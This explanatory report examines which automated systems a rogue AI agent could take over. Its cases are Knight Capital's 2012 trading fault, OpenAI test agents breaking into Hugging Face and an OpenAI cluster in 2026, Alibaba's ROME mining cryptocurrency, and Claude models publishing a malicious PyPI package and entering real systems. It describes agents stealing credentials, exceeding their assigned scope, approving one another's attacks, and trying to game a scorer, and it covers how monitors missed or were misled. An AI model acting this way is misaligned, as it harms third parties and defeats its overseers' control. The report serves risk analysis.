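# Which existing automated infrastructures a rogue AI agent could take over, and how much leverage each would give

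## What automated infrastructure is and how its leverage is judged

Automated infrastructure consists of systems that do consequential work on instructions from software, without a person handling each instruction. A cloud provider starts thousands of computers when a program asks for them. A package registry, the public store from which developers' computers download software, sends a new release to every machine that requests it. Banks move money this way, advertising platforms show messages to chosen audiences, and controllers in a water plant open and close valves. A control point is the interface through which software sends instructions to such a system. These instructions used to come from programs that followed fixed scripts, but AI agents now send some of them. In several published threat models, an AI gains influence through systems like these, which people have already built and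 connected, rather than through machines of its own.

Owners opened their systems to software for ordinary commercial reasons. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), named faster execution and some lower costs as the benefits of automated trading in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). It added that, without proper controls, the same speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Most of these connections run through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program makes requests of another. The receiving system checks the form of the request and its credential, which is a password, key or token accepted as proof of permission. It usually cannot check why the request was made, or whether a person, a script or an AI wrote it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research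 Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes schemes that could change this, under which an agent would prove its own identity and whom it acts for, instead of passing as its user.

### How an AI agent acts

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and use of tools. The agent repeatedly plans a step, takes it and adjusts to the result until it finishes or needs a person's input. For example, an agent asked to file receipts from a business trip might read each photograph, categorize the expense and submit it through the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might ask whether to check the expense policy before trying again.

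A language model by itself only produces text. *AgentBound* (2025) describes how that text leads to action. The model writes a structured instruction, ordinary software interprets it and runs the corresponding tool, and the model reads the result before its next step. An agent without a connection to an expense system can read a receipt but can't file it. What an agent can do therefore depends on its tools and credentials as well as on the model's ability.

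AI agents are increasingly given tools that can change things, such as files or account balances, rather than only read or analyse data. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute examined 177,436 agent tools for *How are AI agents used?* (2026), all published for the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Tools that change things grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads show what people installed, not how often agents used it. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Much of the shift came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. A browser gives an agent more control points than a tool for sending one cryptocurrency, because it can reach every service for which the agent has a login.

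CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in May that organisations were increasingly using agents in mission-critical environments. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it released jointly with agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to consider whether something less risky than an agent could handle a repetitive task.

### Rogue agents, misuse and loss of control

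A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside the authority its developer or operator gave it, whatever its motive. Authority is narrower than technical permission. An operator may give an agent a credential that opens far more than the task requires. If the agent uses that extra access, every system involved will record a valid request, even though nobody authorised the action.

The definition covers both an agent that pursues ends of its own and one that pursues its assigned task recklessly, treating barriers as obstacles to get past. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were rogue on this definition, whatever their reasons. Motive matters a great deal for predicting what an agent will do next, but it doesn't change the harm done by, for example, deleting a database. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues,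 2025) similarly counts both misalignment, where a model's goals conflict with what people intended, and malfunction as possible triggers of a disaster. It argues that malfunctions might still occur even if someone solved alignment. An agent that blunders while staying within its instructions is not rogue, though vague instructions can make it hard to tell whether an agent has stayed within them.

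Some security specialists use the term more narrowly. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project lists "Rogue Agents" as a risk, and Auth0, a company that sells login software, summarises the entry as compromised agents that stray from their intended scope, acting harmfully or pursuing hidden goals. Read literally, that description excludes an agent that overreached without being compromised.

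Misuse differs from rogue behavior in that a person chooses the harmful aim and the AI carries it out. Investigators can then look for a culprit, and a provider can close the culprit's account. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that an agent will read, also counts as misuse because a person chose the aim, even though the agent departs from what its operator wanted. Cases of misuse are still good evidence about infrastructure, because a control point that accepts an instruction from a criminal's AI would accept the same instruction from a rogue agent, but they tell us little about whether an agent would send that instruction unprompted.

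Loss of control is a much higher bar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". An agent that exceeds its authority but is shut down by its operator the next day falls far short of this definition. According to the report, AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Three features of that environment affect the risk: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and which actions it has permission to take. The report also lists the lack of detailed threat modelling as a gap in the evidence.

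Some definitions of loss of control set a lower bar. Stix and colleagues found that definitions vary widely, and one they quote, from a US Senate bill, would include any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which is nearly the definition of a rogue agent. They worry that loose usage will lead to false alarms, and instead grade events by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The mildest grade, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. A rogue agent can fall anywhere on that scale, depending heavily on what it can reach.

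### Five questions about a control point

Leverage is the size of the real-world effect that access to a control point makes possible, relative to the effort needed. No common unit measures the effects of both a bank transfer and an open valve, so comparing cases requires asking the same questions about each.

An agent's operator may have given it a credential for the infrastructure, or the agent may have come across one, opened an account as any customer would, or broken in. Getting access accounts for most of the effort considered when judging leverage. The usual safeguard is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires, preferably through credentials that soon expire.

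One measure of leverage is how far a single instruction reaches. It might change one file, or it might pass automatically to every machine that trusts the sender. Reach can also come from the model that agents share. As Stein points out, many agents run on the same underlying model, so a fault in a widely used model carries over to every agent built on it.

Leverage depends partly on how fast an instruction takes effect. Speed matters mainly relative to how long defenders need to notice, work out what is happening and respond.

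Reversibility is how quickly and completely someone can undo an action. Restoring a file from a backup may take minutes, but nobody can unsend an e-mail that a customer has read. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The study covered only one company's models. It also classified each call in isolation, so it would miss a series of individually reversible steps that together did lasting damage.

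One question in judging leverage is where the human gates are, meaning the steps at which a person must approve or carry out an action before it takes effect. In the same study, 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved "in some way", which is a looser condition than a gate. People also tend to require fewer manual approvals as they gain experience. Among people using Anthropic's coding agent, newcomers let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that what counts is being able to intervene when it matters. Whether watching can replace a gate seems to depend on how fast the infrastructure acts.

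The answers describe leverage held, meaning what an agent's access would have allowed. Incident reports mostly document leverage used, which is what the agent did with that access. Judging a case by leverage used alone makes a near miss look harmless. Leverage held is easy to exaggerate, though, because a credential may appear to permit actions that another safeguard would have blocked.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

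On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American brokerage Knight Capital traded out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Like a rogue agent, the software sent valid instructions that nobody at the firm wanted, though no attacker or AI agent was involved. The SEC reconstructed the episode in detail.

Knight's order router took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July the firm began installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg, so flagged orders that reached the eighth server started the old function. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped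 once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counting step elsewhere without retesting the function. As a result, the server kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders.

The router already had access to the market because it was built to send orders there. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, and exchanges had no reason to refuse its orders. The case therefore doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to gain access.

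From 212 customer orders, Knight's router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order, covering more than 397 million shares. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Some other market participants got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second and lost about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails, starting at about 8:01, that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

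No person had to approve Knight's orders before the router sent them to the exchanges, and no automatic check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight relied on staff to watch its trading. Senior staff saw positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool displayed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when volumes were high. The firm had no procedures for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. This counts against Anthropic's view of oversight, at least for systems that act this quickly, because the staff who saw the problem had no ready way to stop it.

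Knight made the problem worse when it tried to reverse the change. It removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Halting the router could prevent further trades but could not undo earlier ones. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to deliver. The $460 million loss came from these positions. Knight later agreed to pay a further $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first under the regulator's rule on brokers' market access (SEC, 2013).

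The router had more leverage than was used in this incident. The fault traded whatever stocks were in the 212 orders, without targeting any, and no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped it at a given sum. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades were accumulating, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The long and short positions together reached $6.65 billion, more than three thousand times the limit.

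## Cloud clusters in the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Control of a cloud cluster gives far more general leverage than control of Knight Capital's router, which could only trade, because a cluster runs almost any software that an authorised account submits. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into clusters at Hugging Face and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own clusters. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes this as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

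### What a cluster administrator can do

A cluster is a group of computers that software manages as a single pool. A user specifies a program and the number of copies to run, and orchestration software chooses computers with room, starts the copies and replaces any that crash. Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestration software, ran the clusters in this incident. It starts and stops programs in small units called pods, which run on computers called nodes.

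AI companies need orchestration partly because an agent in training may practise on a great many tasks at once, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba about its agent ROME, describes one orchestration system. Other programs can use this system to create and start a sandbox, check its condition and resource use, and stop it or save its contents.

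Programs on a cluster need credentials, such as database passwords, which Kubernetes stores as "secrets" and supplies to them. An administrator account can start, change or stop everything that runs on the cluster. It can also read the secrets, which often give it access to databases, source code and other companies' services outside the cluster. Root access is narrower because it gives full control of a single computer, and a cluster administrator in effect has it on every computer in the cluster.

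Engineers start and stop pods all day, so orchestration software normally carries out an administrator's instruction immediately, without a second person's approval. A company can also issue accounts with fewer permissions, such as one that can view a cluster but not change it.

### Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The company had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated at OpenAI's request. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched communicated without permission, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's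 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents used an internal server that OpenAI had provided for installing software as a message board, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

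The agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Two days later, one of them found 14 working login tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Hugging Face lets people upload datasets, and its servers automatically process the files so that visitors can preview them. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own commands on those servers. According to OpenAI, they went from a single server to administrative or machine-level control in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

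The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that do this processing, and gained root access on at least one node. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, including a 731 MB file from one user's account. They placed part of what they had copied in public repositories.

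OpenAI describes the agents' access to one Hugging Face cluster as equivalent to an administrator's but also as "read-only", which would have let them view the cluster but not change it. In two connected clusters, however, the agents started their own pods, so they could alter some of the company's infrastructure.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

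### OpenAI's research cluster, 13 to 19 July

After Hugging Face locked them out, agents at OpenAI moved through OpenAI's internal network between 13 and 19 July. They gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The cluster supported OpenAI's virtual machines, the kind of environment in which the company tests its agents.

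Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different unreleased model. They found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the server that had hosted the message board. Ending an agent's run therefore does not necessarily end the access it obtained, because later agents can use the key material it leaves behind.

The agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them. Some of these secrets belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also created load balancers, which direct incoming internet traffic, and this may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

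OpenAI's responders shut down six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They then began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. Rebuilding is the usual remedy after an intruder has held administrator rights, because they could have left changes almost anywhere. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the Hugging Face attack.

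### What the agents could have done

Administrator rights over OpenAI's research cluster would presumably have let the agents halt every experiment on it. Their credentials for Hugging Face's databases and cloud accounts might have let them erase data or interfere with models that other people download. They did neither. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The company also checked its published packages and container images (the bundled programs that clusters run) and found them clean. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or on how its products worked.

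The agents came closest to altering Hugging Face's software on 13 July, when they changed a private code repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add a change to the main code. The proposal triggered an automatic workflow, but nobody merged it and no release included it. A merged change could have reached other people's computers, much as a new release does through a public package registry.

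Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent made every destructive request to the cloud provider with a setting that simulates the action instead of carrying it out (Fortune, 2026). He thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. This is good evidence that the agents used little leverage. It's weaker evidence of restraint, because a simulated request is also an easy way to learn what a credential permits, and an agent that had some use for deleting things could have sent the same request again for real.

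The early stop on 12 July ended most of the leading agents before they had finished exploring what they had reached, so nobody knows whether they would have kept using it so lightly.

However, the agents controlled less than they touched. One used a stolen credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations connected to Hugging Face's systems, but this doesn't show that it could access all of them. Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained a worker's temporary credential and tried to use it to read the cluster's secrets. The cluster denied the request because the credential followed the principle of least privilege and covered only that worker's own node and pod. Most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded also failed, though the few that worked were enough to carry out the intrusion.

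Some of the harm is permanent. Hugging Face could rebuild its compromised nodes and replace its credentials, but it can't undo the copying of private files. It also advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The volume of agents' activity can cause an outage even if no agent intends one. It had knocked out OpenAI's internal software server on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

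Human approval played a small part. On 10 July, some agents asked for access to restricted Hugging Face datasets, as any user can. According to METR, a few got it, while others received no answer or wanted datasets for which they couldn't apply. An agent with a valid cluster credential needed no comparable approval to get into the cluster. Agents sometimes waited for approval from one another. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In a log, this kind of approval looks like a human check, although no person is involved.

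### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they did not need Hugging Face's help to find them. But they had also read the published paper on the test, and they expected the test's automatic scorer to reject any flag obtained by the wrong route.

Many of the tasks could not be solved as intended. ExploitGym estimates that roughly 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents given such tasks already had a flag and were looking for a way to make it look legitimate. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

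OpenAI found that the campaign did not improve the agents' scores, so it was pointless even by their own standard. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had on the first night.

OpenAI gives more weight to a simpler motive, that agents went looking for solutions online, though the accounts mostly overlap. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, wrote in a summary under the same title that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's clusters might be connected to the machines that hosted its test, which would have let it swap in easier targets. METR could not tell whether the coordinator had any good reason to think so, and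 the agents it sent to look found no connection.

The agents' behavior matters for threat models because some theories of AI risk hold that an agent with almost any goal will find it useful to gain resources and access. OpenAI describes something similar on a small scale. Some agents, with no evident goal beyond passing a test, stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

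According to METR, the prompts made it clear that agents should use only the specified flaw. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and one wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. OpenAI has trained its models to collaborate in some settings, which may explain why they readily took on work from unfamiliar agents.

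These findings about motive have two weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or nearly so, and had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The investigation also stopped at 13 July, so it doesn't cover the takeover of OpenAI's cluster. The only account of motive for that takeover is OpenAI's own, which attributes the agents' actions to their attempts to solve the tests.

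### How long detection took

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. It uses language models to separate real signals from routine noise in its security records, and a combination of signals revealed the agents. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* says the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems, rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed off a path. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

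Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents had carried it out.

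OpenAI had several earlier chances to find out. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but advised that the run could continue. After the 4 July outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software server. The responders rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Those leading the response did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response.

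On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. The agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because of this delay.

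The delay on 19 July is more worrying than the nine days, because the monitoring worked that day. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and started a pod with high privileges on the company's cluster at 16:35. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Staff at Knight Capital also had a warning while the software was still acting.

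OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which AI models read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company refined the monitoring on this incident, so the estimate may overstate how well it would catch unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one on 27 June.

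### The "warning shot" and the missing safeguards

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and sees it as evidence that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) had used the same phrase a month earlier and warned that utilities, banks and hospitals could face greater risk as more capable systems become available.

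One objection is that OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that apply to its customers' agents. The test was meant to measure the most the models could do, so OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic review that its products use. Many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents had enough budget to keep trying for days. OpenAI calls this a rare combination of events.

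OpenAI's later experiments partly support the objection. When the company ran models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. METR did not study whether the classifiers would have prevented the attack, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

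So July's events reveal little about how often a customer's agent would attempt a similar intrusion. They are more informative about how vulnerable the infrastructure is, because Hugging Face's ordinary production defences were all running when agents without safeguards attacked. Those defences would face such agents again if someone removed the safeguards from a capable open-weight model and ran it. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

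Developers also routinely turn safeguards off, for the same reason OpenAI did. Some of the least restrained agents therefore run inside the companies with the most capable models, close to valuable clusters. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing. Even a hundredfold reduction in the number of willing agents might leave a few among tens of thousands, and in July one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others within hours.

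### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

An agent can also misuse a cluster without administrator rights, by misdirecting computing power that its developers have assigned to it. ROME, the Alibaba agent, did this during training. *Let It Flow*, its developers' paper, reports that it diverted graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, to mining cryptocurrency. It also opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the training system. Neither action was requested in a prompt or required by ROME's tasks.

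Mining took ROME little effort because it already had access to the processors, but the effect was also small. The mining slowed the training, raised its cost, and exposed the developers to legal trouble, but they could end it by stopping the run. In their account, they don't say how much computing power ROME diverted, for how long, or who would have received the cryptocurrency, so it's impossible to tell whether the mining could have paid for anything, such as computers elsewhere.

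The developers describe the behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, in an agent free to use tools and run code. This is a more modest explanation than an AI earning money for its own purposes. However, they don't explain how mining could have helped the agent earn a reward, so the cause remains unclear.

ROME's developers learned of the problem from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than from their training data. Early one morning, the firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs with no obvious pattern. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and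 running code.

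## Software distribution and the malicious package uploaded by Claude Mythos 5

Taking over a cluster gives an agent one company's computers, but a software distribution channel can put the agent's code on the computers of thousands of unrelated owners, who have set them to download and run what the channel supplies. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model under test, published a malicious package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package in under an hour, after fifteen computers had installed it.

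### How registries and update channels work

Programmers usually build on packages, which are bundles of code for common jobs such as reading a spreadsheet or connecting to a database. An installer program downloads these packages from a registry such as PyPI. Anyone can open an account on PyPI and publish, and nobody reviews a release before it becomes available. PyPI answers about 81,000 requests a second on average, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

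Most packages depend on other packages. When a developer installs one, the installer also fetches its dependencies, their dependencies, and so on. The developer chose the first package but may never have heard of the people who wrote the rest. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) describes a compromised package whose reach through indirect dependencies exceeded 300,000 downloads a day.

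Developers can "pin" a package by telling the installer to accept only one exact version. Without a pin, the installer usually takes the newest release, even if it came out a minute ago. Many companies have servers that rebuild and test their software automatically, so often no person is watching the installation. A Python package can also run code during installation, so a malicious one may cause harm before anyone uses it.

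Vendors mostly distribute commercial software through their own update channels. When a vendor releases a new version, customers' computers check that it came from the vendor and install it, often without asking. Customers chose to trust the vendor once and don't decide again for each update. An outsider can't publish through such a channel without first getting into the vendor's systems, whereas package registries are designed to let strangers publish.

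### What happened in July 2026

Anthropic was running a capture-the-flag test, a hacking exercise much like OpenAI's ExploitGym. According to its prompt, Mythos 5 was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran its test without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

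Mythos 5 soon reached the real internet and set out to publish a malicious package for its fictional target to install. It wrote early on that doing this on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the registry was part of the simulation. Publishing the package took about 1,400 actions, including a failed attempt to pay for a service.

The package reached 15 systems. Anthropic now believes that all of them belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, no ordinary developer ran the code. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials during the check, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database, the only outside system it entered. An agent that publishes to a registry doesn't choose who will be affected, and Mythos 5 did not know this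 company existed when it published the package.

Accounts differ slightly on how long the package was available. Anthropic first said roughly an hour, then about 90 minutes, and finally corrected this to less than an hour. Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public logs and reported in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes of publication and that the main Python installer had downloaded it 19 times that day. Quarantine stops people from installing a package while an administrator decides whether to delete it, which may explain the shorter time. The 19 downloads may represent fewer than 19 computers, because one computer can download a package more than once.

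Anthropic says PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Heute, says a security expert in Vienna spotted it. Both accounts could be right, because reports from trusted outsiders can trigger PyPI's automatic quarantine. A report from a person or an outside scanner may therefore have started the removal that Anthropic calls automatic.

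PyPI didn't need to know that an AI had written the package to quarantine it. The quarantine prevented further installations, but Mythos 5 had already copied credentials. It also didn't stop the agent, which was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time. Anthropic identified the incident on 24 July, six days after Mythos 5 published the package, during a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

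### The other incidents and the search for more

Claude models entered real systems in three other incidents, all in tests built by Irregular. In one, the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, downloading user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleting a user's account. In another, the test environment shut down an internal research model's target on schedule. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 other addresses and broke into a company's application, but stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

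The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved a test version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit. A fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and seven more attempts failed. The model then gained administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the others, largely because the model had tried to stop.

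Anthropic's July review of 141,006 test runs missed the January case because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

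Anthropic is unlikely to have missed many comparable cases in a search this large, but it relied on Claude to judge other Claude models, and those judgments can be wrong. In Anthropic's own experiments, one of its existing monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed only the actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. The large search found the Mythos 5 run again, so it wasn't misled in that case, but it might have missed a subtler one.

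### How the September assessment corrected the July account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. The company was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped by itself.

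Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, added two alignment failures to the explanation. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

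Several experiments led to this change. In one, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified a result this way only three times, or about 1% of the time. It could evidently recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan.

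Other experiments used resampling, which restarts a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with edits to what it has just seen. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%.

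This result is the best evidence against the July account. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Mythos 5 did give up its original route to PyPI when a line of text explicitly said the system was live and on the public internet, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated registry instead. So its beliefs had some effect, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

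Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted an instruction to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays if the instruction was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% after three more turns. This is a problem for operators who rely on a rule given at the start of a long job, since this run lasted 1,881 actions.

The other models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 knew that the company it was attacking was real but assumed that it had permission. Evidence that the company was a genuine business made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero. The internal research model's decision to stop, which had looked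 encouraging in July, turned out to be partly luck. In replays from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. These gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but the company considers this evidence inconclusive. It found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had pursued a goal beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

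Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, which makes it harder to blame the faulty setup alone.

### Whether newer models would do the same

Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation to test how other models would behave. The only way to reach the flag was outside the permitted scope, and an automated auditor simulated the surrounding internet. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Anthropic's newest models at the time, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

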